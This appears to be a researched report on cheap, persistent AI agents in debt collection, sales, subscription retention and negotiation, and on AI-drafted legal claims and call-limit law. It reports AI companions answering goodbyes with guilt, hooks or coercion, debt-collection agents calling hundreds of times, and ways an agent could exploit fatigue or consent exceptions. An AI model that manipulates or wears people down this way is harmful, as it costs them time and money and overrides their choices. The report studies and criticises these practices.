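The results were similar for the Chinese lender's small debts. Near the 300-yuan cutoff, the average overdue payment was about 143 yuan. After a year, people had collected 4.6 percentage points more of it than AI had, or 6.6 yuan (about 90 US cents). A human caller earns more than that in basic wages in six minutes. Once Choi and colleagues subtracted wages, the difference between AI and people on these debts was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. On larger debts, people still collected slightly more after wages when the researchers weighted the cases by value.

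There is one hint that persistence itself brings in money. Human callers called less after the first month, while the AI kept calling borrowers who hadn't paid. It phoned each of them almost twice a day for the rest of the year, which adds up to around 600 calls to someone who never paid. Between day 30 and day 360, the AI callers collected another 9.5% of the overdue amount and the human callers another 5.1%. The calls may have worn some borrowers down. But the AI also had more left to collect, including from people a human would have persuaded in the first week, so we can't tell how much of its catching up was due to the calls.

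On this evidence, persistent AI calling in debt collection looks more cheap than effective. The people called still lose time, which doesn't appear in the collector's accounts. Nutun expected Zoey to spend 230 hours talking to people that day, which would also take 230 hours of their time.

A lender loses money if its calls alienate customers, as the missed payments in China show. A company that buys old debts has no future monthly payments to lose, so it has more reason than the original lender to keep an ineffective caller running.

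Mistaken calls also cost the company little. Richards (2026), in *Credit One called noncustomers with a prerecorded AI voice*, describes a lawsuit alleging that Credit One Bank used a recording or AI voice to phone people who weren't its customers, and kept calling after they asked it to stop. A company has some reason to remove wrong numbers and settled debts from its list when employees make the calls, but doing so saves it very little when AI makes them.

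None of these studies measured how many people pay money they don't owe just to stop the phone ringing. Choi and colleagues counted repayments, which is also what a collector records in its accounts. If Ben had paid his $266 a second time, ProCollect's records could have shown a successful collection. To find such cases, a researcher would have to sample paid debts, check the original documents, and see whether wrongly pursued people paid more often after ten calls than after two.

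## Repeated offers in sales, cancellations and negotiation

Attrition should work well against people who want to cancel and badly against people who don't want to buy, because hanging up has different consequences for them. Someone who hangs up on a salesperson keeps her money, and the company loses a few cents' worth of an AI agent's time. A customer who hangs up while trying to cancel a subscription is still charged, just as someone who hangs up on a debt collector still owes the debt. In a negotiation over something like rent, both sides lose the deal if either walks away.

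### Sales calls

*Machines vs. Humans* (2019), the best-known experiment on AI sales calls, predates today's language models. Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to a tightly scripted sales call from either an AI or a human worker. When the AI didn't disclose that it was a machine, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

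Disclosure also made the calls much shorter. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* that machines never get frustrated or tired. This gives them little advantage when customers end the call early.

The penalty was smaller when the AI disclosed late in the conversation that it was an AI, and among customers who had used AI before. It may have shrunk since 2019, as talking to software has become ordinary. But the timing result gives companies a reason to delay disclosure until the customer has heard most of the pitch.

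A newer trial found no such penalty, though it used text chat. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, an AI sales agent, on 100 websites between May and September 2026. On the 20 sites that already had staff answering live chats, the trial randomly offered visitors either Javo or the usual staff. Javo's greeting said it was an AI. Of the visitors who chatted with Javo, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Each conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

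Javo achieved this result without continuing to press visitors who said no. It could greet a visitor unprompted only once per visit, and its rules banned tactics such as false urgency and invented scarcity. Its typical conversation was eight messages long, compared with nine for the human staff.

Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and some of the results are odd. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with having no chat, and by 16.9% compared with a general-purpose model in the same chat window. Those figures imply that the general-purpose model cut revenue per visitor by about 6%, which is a lot for a chat window that 92% of visitors ignored. The comparison with staff doesn't depend on these figures, but it is limited because people who open a chat on a shopping site usually want something, whereas the customers in Luo and colleagues' study were answering a call they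 hadn't asked for.

Nobody seems to have published a sales experiment with a current voice agent. In the nearest field experiment, which was about hiring, Jabarian and Henkel (2026, *Voice AI in Firms*) found that job applicants were 12% more likely to get an offer if an AI voice agent interviewed them instead of a person. So people will talk seriously to a voice agent when they might get a job, but someone who answers a sales call has no such reason to stay on the line.

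### Keeping people who want to leave

People often have to stay on the phone to cancel a subscription, as SiriusXM's customers did. The number of offers a company can profitably make them depends on how much each offer costs to make.

Suppose a subscriber who decides not to cancel is worth another $60 to the company after any discount, and each offer takes two minutes. With an employee at $31 an hour, an offer costs about $1.03 and pays for itself if one customer in 58 accepts. With an AI agent at $2.40 an hour, it costs 8 cents and pays for itself if one in 750 accepts. At that acceptance rate, the company would take up 25 hours of its customers' time to bring in $60. If customers value their time at $30 an hour, those 25 hours are worth $750 to them.

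This leaves out the customers who get angry and warn their friends. Research on AI companions, chatbots marketed as friends or romantic partners, gives some idea of how much an agent annoys people by trying to keep them from leaving. Users of these apps often say goodbye before they close the chat, which gives the app a chance to respond. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined three sets of conversations and found that 12% to 23% contained a farewell, depending on the set. Longer conversations were more likely to have one.

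The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four exchanges and said goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye tried to keep the user there, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never used these tactics. The tactics appeared after only a few minutes with a new user, so they don't depend on a long relationship.

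To see whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave at once or carry on for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the two:

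| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intent to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hook ("before you go", one more thing) | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demanding an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Complaining that it's too soon | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
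| Guilt ("I need you!") | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, seems to refer to messages. Time rose about sixfold at most, or by about 82 seconds.

Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time or messages for any of the replies. The hook worked through curiosity, while the other replies made people angry enough to write back, often briefly. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they did so politely or softened their reply in some other way. Many people evidently find it rude to leave a conversation abruptly, even with software. A retention agent could exploit that, since each polite reply gives it another turn.

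Guilt and coercion annoyed people and kept them for well under a minute longer. The hook kept people longest and didn't make them want to quit any more than before, so a company that tests its scripts will probably end up using something similar. "Before I close your account, can I check one thing?" is the same trick, and few customers would object to hearing it once. But the experiment randomised only the first reply to a goodbye, so it doesn't show how people would feel about the fifth.

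In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,160 people chat for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and the hook worked equally well on both groups. This result does not support the idea that longer conversations weaken people's ability to leave, although 15 minutes of pleasant chat is a mild test compared with an hour on a cancellation line.

### A robot that adjusts its demands to a face

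An agent could also watch for the moment when someone is ready to give in. In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026), 66 university students in Türkiye negotiated with a small humanoid robot about a shared holiday. They had ten minutes to agree on the destination, accommodation, season and activities. Each side's own preferences gave every possible deal a score between 0 and 1, and both sides scored zero if they failed to agree.

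Before each offer, the robot works out a target, which is the score it wants from the deal it is about to propose:

target = t² × deadline target + (1 − t²) × reaction target

Here t is the share of the ten minutes already used. Early on, the robot mostly reacts to the person. Near the end, t² approaches 1 and the deadline takes over, which pushes the robot towards a deal. The reaction target is:

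reaction target = score of the robot's last offer + a² × e − (1 − a²) × m × c

- **e** is the emotion signal, from −1 to 1.
- **a** measures how often the person changes approach after the robot does, from 0.25 to 0.75.
- **c** is how much better the person's recent offers have become for the robot, and **m** is a weight that rises from 0.5 to 1 over the session. This last term rewards a person who concedes with a concession in return.

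Software uses a camera to estimate how pleasant the person's feelings look and how excited or calm the person seems. The emotion signal is larger the more these estimates have changed since the last round. It is positive if the two changes add up to a rise and negative if they add up to a fall.

Suppose the session is half over, the robot's last offer was worth 0.80 to it, a is 0.5, the deadline target is 0.70 and the person's offers haven't changed. If the person looks pleased and e is 0.2, the reaction target is 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.85, and the overall target is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.81. If the person looks disappointed and e is −0.2, the overall target is 0.74. So the robot raises its demand when the person looks pleased and lowers it when they look disappointed.

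Each student negotiated twice, in random order, with two versions of the robot. Both used these formulas. One had fixed face-reading software, while the other's software learned from the student's own face during a six-minute practice session and kept learning during the negotiation. With the adapting version:

- The robot's average score rose from 0.73 to 0.75.
- The share of the students' moves that were concessions, meaning they gave up something of their own to the robot's benefit, rose from 28.1% to 37.4%.
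- The students' own scores barely changed (0.76 and 0.75), and the difference could easily be chance.

The gains are small, and their cause is unclear. The extra concessions didn't statistically account for the robot's higher score. The adapting software also produced a much more variable emotion signal, so the robot may have done better because its demands varied more, not because it read faces better. Nobody checked the readings against what the students felt. Both versions reacted to faces, so the comparison can't show whether reacting to faces beats ignoring them. In students' first sessions, which carry-over couldn't have affected, the gains are smaller and could be zero.

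Keskin and colleagues warn that a fully self-interested version could exploit people by making aggressive offers when they show signs of mental fatigue or frustration. They did not test this. The sessions were short, with a five-minute break between them, and nobody measured how tired the students were.

The formulas suggest that this particular robot might go easier on a tired person. Tiredness would probably show up as falling arousal, which makes the signal negative and lowers the robot's target. Frustration is more worrying, because if someone gets angry and their arousal rises by more than their pleasantness falls, the signal is positive and the robot holds firm. A designer who wanted to exploit tiredness would only have to make falling arousal raise the target, and could test over a few thousand calls whether that made money. On the phone, the agent would have to judge arousal from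 the person's voice, and Keskin and colleagues already plan to add sound.

### More terms than a person can track

An agent can also use up someone's attention by adding terms to a negotiation. In a dispute over a $120 refund, it might bring in a voucher, loyalty points and a rebooking fee, each with its own deadline. The person then has to compare combinations of these, which software can do easily.

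*From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) measured how many terms people can handle in a negotiation. In the study, 32 people played a tenant negotiating a lease with GPT-4 as the landlord, over one, three, five or seven issues. Each issue had seven options, and each side saw only its own scores. For utility bills, the middle option gave the tenant 55 points and the landlord 65. If the rent covered all the utilities and cleaning, the tenant got 100 and the landlord 35, a total of 15 more points. A good negotiator would take that deal and give the landlord something on another issue, such as pets or the length of the lease. To do this, the tenant has to work out what the landlord cares about and remember it while discussing everything else.

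People managed this with up to three issues. Their scores, as a share of the maximum possible, fell by about a standard deviation when the number of issues rose from three to five, and by about as much again from five to seven. They also took longer to start typing, went back to earlier proposals more often and made larger concessions.

A display helped because they no longer had to rely on memory. It showed a grid with one row per issue and shaded the options that were good for the tenant and that the landlord seemed likely to accept. A bar underneath showed how close the two sides were to a deal and which side it favoured.

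The display estimated the landlord's preferences from its offers using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities from evidence. It started with all seven options on an issue equally likely, at about 14% each. If the landlord proposed the fourth option, the program multiplied that option's probability by up to 0.8, its two neighbours' by 0.4 and the rest by 0.1, then rescaled them to add up to 100%. After one such offer, the fourth option stood at 40%, its neighbours at 20% each and the other four at 5% each. Further adjustments lowered the probability of options outside the range the landlord had been proposing.

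With the display, scores no longer fell significantly as issues were added. At seven issues, the display brought deals 12.4 points closer to the best available, where neither side could gain without the other losing. At one issue, where there is little to remember, it made almost no difference. People who had the display also conceded in smaller steps and reported less mental effort.

Everyone negotiated first without the display and then with it, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose that order because people who had seen the display might have kept using what it taught them. Participants improved most when negotiating seven issues and hardly at all when negotiating one. Practice alone wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, but it might, since the hardest task leaves the most to learn. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the display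 shortened or lengthened the conversations.

Parmar and Silpasuwanchai attribute the drop in scores to mental overload, not fatigue. Even a rested person on the phone with an agent would struggle to hold seven terms in mind, so a break wouldn't help much, but pen and paper or a written summary of the offers would. Overload and fatigue may be hard to tell apart over a long evening, though. In the pilot study, people got noticeably tired once there were more than five issues, so the researchers added breaks and a 15-minute limit.

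### Whether more turns bring agreement

Suppose a buyer has raised an objection and the agent can choose to continue. Another turn might answer the objection, harden her resistance or make her leave. Teja, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *SmartSalesBench*, varied the number of turns directly, but with simulated buyers. Language models played both the phone seller and twelve reluctant customers, such as a loyal iPhone user and a pensioner who worried that a new phone would be too complicated. With the model they judged most reliable, the results were:

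| Maximum turns | Conversations ending in a purchase | Average turns used |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.1% | 3.9 |
| 10 | 24.2% | 8.4 |
| 20 | 22.9% | 8.3 |

Raising the limit from five turns to ten more than doubled sales. Raising it to twenty had no further effect, mainly because most conversations had already ended by the tenth turn, in a sale or because the buyer had used a phrase that made the program stop. The experiment is therefore only a weak test of prolonging a conversation, though it is a fair test of cutting one short.

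The simulated buyers' interest provides a little more evidence about when to stop. By about the fourth turn, those who eventually bought were clearly more interested than the rest, whose interest levelled off at around the third turn and then fell. Bringing in a store manager to offer a bigger discount to buyers who were still unenthusiastic after five turns raised sales only from 24.2% to 25.4%, which could be chance. In these simulations, extra turns helped when the agent still had a useful argument to make.

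That partly reflects how Teja and colleagues designed the buyers. Each had a particular argument that would start to win it over, such as a trade-in programme for a buyer worried about electronic waste, so an agent with more turns had more chances to find it. The simulation also leaves out the other demands on a real person's time and the way their patience runs down even when the arguments are good.

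The results from real shoppers in Tannenbaum's trial are consistent with the idea that content matters more than persistence, but they don't prove it. Javo's conversations were a little longer than the general-purpose model's (eight messages compared with six), and a larger share of its customers bought. But Javo also resolved an objection in 60% of conversations, compared with 39% for the other model, and its conversations may have been longer because people who are about to buy tend to ask more questions. Extra calls by the Chinese lender's human debt collectors made no consistent difference.

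Sales results may not carry over to cancellations, though. A reluctant buyer loses nothing by ending the conversation, so the agent reaches a tenth turn only with people who choose to stay. A subscriber who must finish the call to cancel has to listen to the tenth offer even if she isn't interested. If she gives up before the end, the company keeps her subscription without having persuaded her.

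## Claims, appeals and lawsuits

Someone who ignores a debt collector's call has lost nothing yet, but if the collector sues her and she ignores the court papers, she loses the case. Written disputes have deadlines, and someone who misses one can lose a good claim or defence. These deadlines favour whichever side can produce and answer documents cheaply.

AI has made writing much faster, but reading is still slow wherever a person has to make the decision. A chatbot can draft a ten-page appeal in about a minute, and a clerk may need an hour to read it and check that the cases it cites exist. So the tired party in a written dispute may be a clerk, a judge or the owner of a small firm.

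### A denied health insurance claim

A dispute over a medical bill in the US can go through three stages:

1. The insurer receives a claim for treatment and refuses to pay.
2. The patient asks the insurer to reconsider, which is an internal appeal.
3. If the insurer still refuses, the patient can ask an independent reviewer to decide, though only for certain types of claim. This is an external appeal.

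Very few people get past the first stage. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research group KFF, covers insurers that sell plans on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov. These insurers denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks.

| Stage | Number in 2024 | Per 10,000 denials |
|---|---|---|
| Claims denied | About 85 million | 10,000 |
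| Internal appeals | At least 262,982 | 31 |
| Denials upheld on internal appeal | 165,863 | 20 |
| External appeals | At least 5,881 | Fewer than 1 |

Patients won about a third of internal appeals. The published data don't show how often they won external ones.

Patients probably gave up less than a third of the other 85 million claims, since people with strong cases are likely to appeal more often. About a quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and a doctor's office can often fix those by filing again. Many patients also don't know their rights, and those who have never heard of an appeal didn't skip it out of fatigue. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of marketplace customers knew they could take a denial to an outside reviewer.

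The time an appeal takes still matters to patients who know they can file one. If an appeal takes three hours, the patient values an hour at $30, and the chance of winning is one in three, appealing is worthwhile only for bills above $270. If AI cuts the work to half an hour, the threshold falls to $45. Insurers have so far received very few appeals. If patients appealed 5% of denials, insurers would get more than 4 million a year, about sixteen times as many as now, and would have a strong reason to let software answer them.

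Software may already be making many of the denials. In lawsuits filed in 2023, patients accused UnitedHealth and Cigna of using algorithms to refuse payment with little or no proper review by a doctor. The federal data don't show whether those allegations are true, because insurers report the reason for a denial but not whether a person or a program made it. The average denial rate in 2024 was similar to earlier years, so automation has not caused an obvious jump in refusals on these plans, though it could have changed which claims insurers refuse. The data also leave out requests for approval before treatment. KFF points out that AI could reduce the clerical errors that lead to wrongful denials and help patients appeal.

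### Debt suits that nobody answers

A company suing over a debt files a complaint with the court and has a copy delivered to the defendant, who usually has a few weeks to file a written answer. If she doesn't file one, the company can ask for a default judgment, in which the court rules for the company without a trial. The company can then often take money from her wages or bank account.

In 2020 the Pew Charitable Trusts reported that, in places with data, more than 70% of debt suits over the previous decade had ended in default. That figure predates today's chatbots, and a current national rate is hard to find. Some defendants never receive the papers or don't recognise the company that bought their debt. Others owe the money, can't pay, and see no point in answering. The default judgment is the same in all these cases, and would be the same for someone like Ben, whom ProCollect's agent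 called about a debt he had already settled.

According to Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a handful of companies bring most predatory debt suits and aim to win by default. The article cites evidence that corporate filers in state courts use AI, but does not estimate how many suits AI has added.

The effect on filing may be modest, because these companies could already produce complaints from templates, and the filing fee matters more than the cost of drafting. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) puts the federal fee at $405, about double the median in state courts. If AI cuts the cost of drafting a routine complaint from $20 to $1, the total cost of drafting and filing a state suit with a fee of roughly $200 falls by less than 9%.

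AI could make more difference to defendants. A chatbot can explain the deadline and draft an answer in a few minutes, though it can't help defendants who never open their court papers. Suppose each contested case costs the company $1,000 in lawyers' time. This adds an average of $50 to the cost of each suit if 5% of defendants file an answer, and $500 if half do. At $500, suing over a $2,000 credit card bill becomes much less attractive.

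### The surge in complaints about credit reports

Cheap writing also helps people who complain about companies. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about banks, debt collectors and credit reporting agencies and passes them to the company, which normally has 15 days to respond. CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Complaints | Compared with two years earlier |
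|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 2.8 times as many |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 1.7 times as many |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 4.0 times as many |

These annual counts show a fourfold rise in two years, but they end in 2025, so they can't confirm reports of a fivefold rise by September 2026. The bureau says the increases "coincide with" language models and AI agents that help bad actors flood the system. That is a statement about timing, and it only partly fits the data, because complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

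The subject of the complaints is a better clue. In 2025, 88% were about credit reporting. There were about 38 times as many of those complaints as in 2019, and about four times as many complaints about everything else. A tool that helps anyone write a complaint should also produce far more complaints about mortgages and bank accounts, so something particular to credit reports must explain much of the difference. In a separate statement, the CFPB names several possible causes besides AI, including credit repair companies, which charge people to get damaging entries removed, and social media influencers who urge their followers to complain.

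*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates how much of the text AI wrote in 687,241 complaints sent between January 2022 and August 2024. For the first eight months of 2024, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports AI use of 17.4% in California and 16.6% in New York, with a high of 29.2% in Arkansas. Areas with less education used AI somewhat more, which is encouraging if people there used to struggle with formal letters.

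Those estimates put a rough upper limit on how much of the increase AI could explain. If AI helped write 20% of all complaints in 2024, it helped write about 640,000. The total rose by 1.53 million that year, so AI would explain only around 40% of the increase even if none of those complaints would have been sent without it. The 20% estimate comes from complaints with a written account, and others may differ. It also doesn't cover 2025, when complaints rose most and AI tools were better.

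Copying may matter as much as AI, since people could paste in a template with little effort long before chatbots. Frank on Fraud's blog post *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* reports an AI-assisted analysis of more than 3.8 million published complaint narratives, which found that 43% matched templates people had bought or downloaded.

A copied complaint can still be true. The three big credit reporting agencies closed 1.3 million complaints in 2024 by correcting a record or giving some other non-financial relief, and 2.1 million in 2025. Many more people therefore got something they asked for, though complaints grew faster than relief did. The agencies may also have given in and deleted some accurate entries because that took less time than checking them.

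Estimates of fraud are no more reliable. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, but one credit reporting agency made more than 90% of those returns. The count probably depends as much on that agency's policy as on the honesty of the people complaining.

The bureau now tells people to dispute an error with the credit reporting agency before complaining, and it requires them to verify an email address and a mobile number. In the National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, Diane Thompson of that advocacy group accuses the bureau of "deliberately creating barriers." Whatever the bureau's motive, the extra dispute letter is harder on a person with one wrong entry, who has to find another evening to write it, than on a credit repair company, which can build the letter into its software.

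### A tribunal with 70% more work

Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes between workers and employers, is one of the best-documented examples of a public body strained by AI-written claims. According to its *General Manager statement* (2026), its workload was likely to grow by more than 70% in the three years to June 2026. It received 44,039 applications in ten months, almost as many as in the whole previous year, which was a record.

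*Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports early results from the commission's research suggesting that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal cases used AI. The finished research, summarised by Wolters Kluwer (2026), supported the view that AI was adding significantly to the number of applications. AI lowered the administrative, mental and emotional barriers that had made some people give up before filing. It also gave people a plan and an assessment of their chances, which made them more confident about going ahead.

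Some of that confidence is misplaced. Workers can claim unfair dismissal only after a minimum period in the job, and AI tools sometimes suggest that people who haven't served it make a "general protections" claim instead, which has no such requirement. That may be good advice for a worker who was sacked for an unlawful reason, but it is little help to one who simply thinks the sacking was unfair.

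The commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, said that AI which tells a dismissed worker she has 21 days to apply must count as a win for access to justice, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. He was less sure about AI that invents facts or makes a weak claim look stronger. Weak cases have become harder to spot and dispose of quickly, and appeals now arrive with multiple grounds that someone has to address.

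Other people then wait longer. The commission aims to issue 90% of its reserved decisions (those it doesn't give at the hearing) within 12 weeks. It recently missed that target for the first time, Dynamic Business reports. AI is one reason, but the commission also has budget constraints, several major cases on pay and working conditions, and about 1,400 extra rulings that followed from a 2020 court decision.

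Employers have to respond even to weak claims, and a café owner with six staff has no legal department to do it. The commission is trying to reduce this burden by having staff contact both sides within 14 days, often before the employer has filed a response. Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a case document has had to disclose that and check the contents, under rules described in Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*. The commission is also considering an AI voice agent as the first contact on its helpline.

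*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or other credible sources linked a surge in demand to AI. In 87% of them, AI was producing legal or official text, and people usually handled the rest of the process themselves. Most of these people were acting in good faith. Such reports are widespread, but they don't establish that AI caused each surge, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released.

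The length of submissions can be as much of a burden as their number. Some submissions to German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages. Limiting how many claims each person may file would not prevent submissions this long.

### Whether the new claims are any good

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts. The share brought by people without a lawyer had been almost flat for years, but rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards. Filings by lawyers fell only slightly, so people dropping their lawyers can't account for most of the increase.

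Georgetown Law's article objects that filings without a lawyer began rising in 2021, that households were getting deeper into debt, and that software for detecting AI text is unreliable. But if poverty were driving the increase, a larger share of these plaintiffs should have qualified for a court fee waiver, and that share fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Shah and Levy's detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period. It flagged 1% of complaints in 2023 and 18% in early 2026.

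AI-written text is still too rare to explain the whole increase. The extra filings make up about a third of all filings now made without a lawyer, but Cohen-Sasson estimated that 13.9% of recent complaints not written on a standard form showed signs of AI drafting, based on civil rights cases and another large group of cases under federal statutes. However, neither detector would catch someone who asked a chatbot which court to use and then wrote the complaint herself.

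Cohen-Sasson then compared complaints that showed these signs with others from the same period:

| | Signs of AI drafting | No such signs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Case dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, if the court gave judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

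The AI-drafted complaints look more professional but do somewhat worse, though the difference in wins could easily be due to chance. The gap in dismissals may be smaller than it looks because the outcome figures cover only finished cases. AI drafting has become more common over time, so the AI-drafted cases are newer on average, and a new case that has already finished is more likely to be one that a judge dismissed quickly.

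Most of these plaintiffs appear in the sample only once or for the first time, so the results give little support to the idea that a few obsessive people are using AI to file large numbers of lawsuits. The results also don't show that AI gives people a better chance of winning. But if more people file and the success rate stays the same, more people win in total, and Cohen-Sasson argues that being heard has some value even to those who lose.

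This takes up courts' time. Shah and Levy found that cases without a lawyer were not finishing any faster and were creating far more work for each court. By 2025, the number of entries in the court record during the first 180 days of such cases was 158% higher than before AI. Each entry is a motion, response or order that may need attention. A court can't refuse to hear a case because it is busy, and judges have to read complaints filed without a lawyer generously.

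Extra claims lengthen a queue whether or not they are valid. Suppose a tribunal can decide 1,000 claims a month and receives 900. If AI raises filings to 1,500 a month, 3,000 claims will be waiting after six months, and a new applicant will wait three months for a decision.

If half of the extra 600 claims are valid, 300 more people a month are claiming something they are owed. The old queue was short partly because those people had given up. New America's *AI Risks Creating a ‘Demand Machine’ for Governments, Report Warns* makes this argument about public services, where AI exposes needs that friction used to hide. The tribunal needs more staff or a simpler process. A fee high enough to deter 600 applicants would shorten the queue, but people would again abandon valid claims, and Schmitz and colleagues warn that such barriers fall hardest on poorer people.

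If all 600 are empty, the tribunal still receives 450 valid claims a month, and those applicants wait three months because other people used chatbots to file empty claims. Quick screening would help the valid applicants most, but it is harder when an empty claim has neat headings and a page of citations. A tired clerk who rejects claims for sounding like AI will also reject some valid ones.

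## Legal limits on calls and sales pressure

Congress passed the two main US laws against persistent calling in 1977 and 1991, when a company had to pay an employee to keep someone talking. Both also apply to AI agents. They restrict how often a company may call and whether it may use an artificial voice, but do little about what happens after someone answers.

### Seven calls a week for each debt

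The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids debt collectors from harassing people. Under the U.S. Code's *Harassment or abuse* (2023), harassment includes making someone's phone ring, or engaging them in conversation, "repeatedly or continuously with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass".

Congress did not specify how many calls count as "repeatedly", but the CFPB (2020) set a number in Regulation F. A collector is presumed to break the law if it calls someone about a debt more than seven times in seven days, or calls again within seven days of talking to them about it. A collector that stays within both limits is presumed to comply. This rule is a contact cap, a legal or technical limit on how often a company may contact a person in a given period.

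Evidence can overturn either presumption, and the official comments in the CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* give examples. Seven calls in one day can count against a collector, and so can calling someone who has already said he owes nothing, as Ben told ProCollect's AI agent. A collector has a fair excuse for calling straight back if the line drops during a settlement discussion, but not for calling to offer a discount that "expires tomorrow" when it could have offered the same discount all month. The comments also assume that collectors intend the natural consequences of their actions, which should defeat any argument that software can't intend to annoy people.

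The limits apply to each debt separately. Suppose one company is collecting a medical bill and two credit card debts from the same man:

- If he never answers, the company can count each call towards whichever debt it likes. It can therefore call 21 times in seven days, or about 90 times a month.
- If he answers on Monday and they discuss only the medical bill, the company can't call about that bill again until the following Monday. It can still call seven times about each card, or 14 times in all.
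- If they discuss all three debts, it has to wait until the following Monday to call again.

The rule applies no matter who brings up the other debts, so a man who knows it can mention all three in the first conversation and get a week without calls. He can also tell the company to stop calling, and with narrow exceptions it must.

At Autocalls' price of 3 cents each, those 21 calls would cost the company 63 cents, so without the cap it would have little reason to stop there.

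The cap would stop only some of the calling described earlier. Nutun's agent may have called each person about five times a week, which would be within the limit for a single debt. The Chinese lender's AI made almost two calls a day to people who hadn't paid, about double the limit.

An AI agent could also exploit the exception for consent. If someone says "call back on Monday", further calls about that debt don't count towards the limits for up to seven days, or until the two sides talk again. In one of the CFPB's examples, a consumer emails a collector to say that it can call her, and none of the eight unanswered calls it then makes in three days count. An agent could end every conversation by asking whether it may call again, and some people would say yes just to get off the phone.

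The seven-day pause after a conversation may also encourage longer calls. Once someone answers, the company must wait a week before calling again about that debt, so it has a reason to keep the person on the line until they agree to pay. If the caller is an AI agent, the company pays very little for the extra time.

### Lenders, texts and enforcement

Regulation F mainly covers companies that collect debts for others or whose main business is debt collection. It usually doesn't cover a lender collecting its own loans in its own name, so a US bank could copy the Chinese lender's schedule without breaking the seven-call limit. State laws and the federal ban on unfair or abusive practices might still stop the bank. California, for example, applies much of the federal debt collection law to original lenders.

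Texts and emails don't count towards the seven calls, but voicemails do, even if the phone never rings. Collectors can still break the general ban on harassment by sending too many messages. The CFPB's examples are numerous unsolicited texts a day for several days, and seven calls plus a series of unwanted emails in the same week. It sets no numerical limit on messages, so each case depends on its facts.

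The CFPB could change the seven-call limit without new legislation, but the plans listed in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) include no such change. They do include reconsidering which debt collectors are large enough for the bureau to supervise. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Releases Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agenda came out in July 2026 but reflects events only up to 13 January, and that the bureau now has far fewer staff.

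With a smaller regulator, private lawsuits matter more. A person who sues a debt collector and wins can get compensation for actual losses, legal costs and up to an additional $1,000. That $1,000 maximum is the same whether the collector made eight calls or eighty, so it does little to discourage further calls.

### AI voices and consent

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone services, confirmed in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* that this includes AI-generated voices. A company therefore generally needs a person's consent before its voice agent calls them, or written consent if the call is meant to sell something. The agent has to identify the company at the start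 of the call. The FCC also ruled out any exception for technology that claims to be equivalent to a live agent, so a company can't avoid the law by making its agent more fluent.

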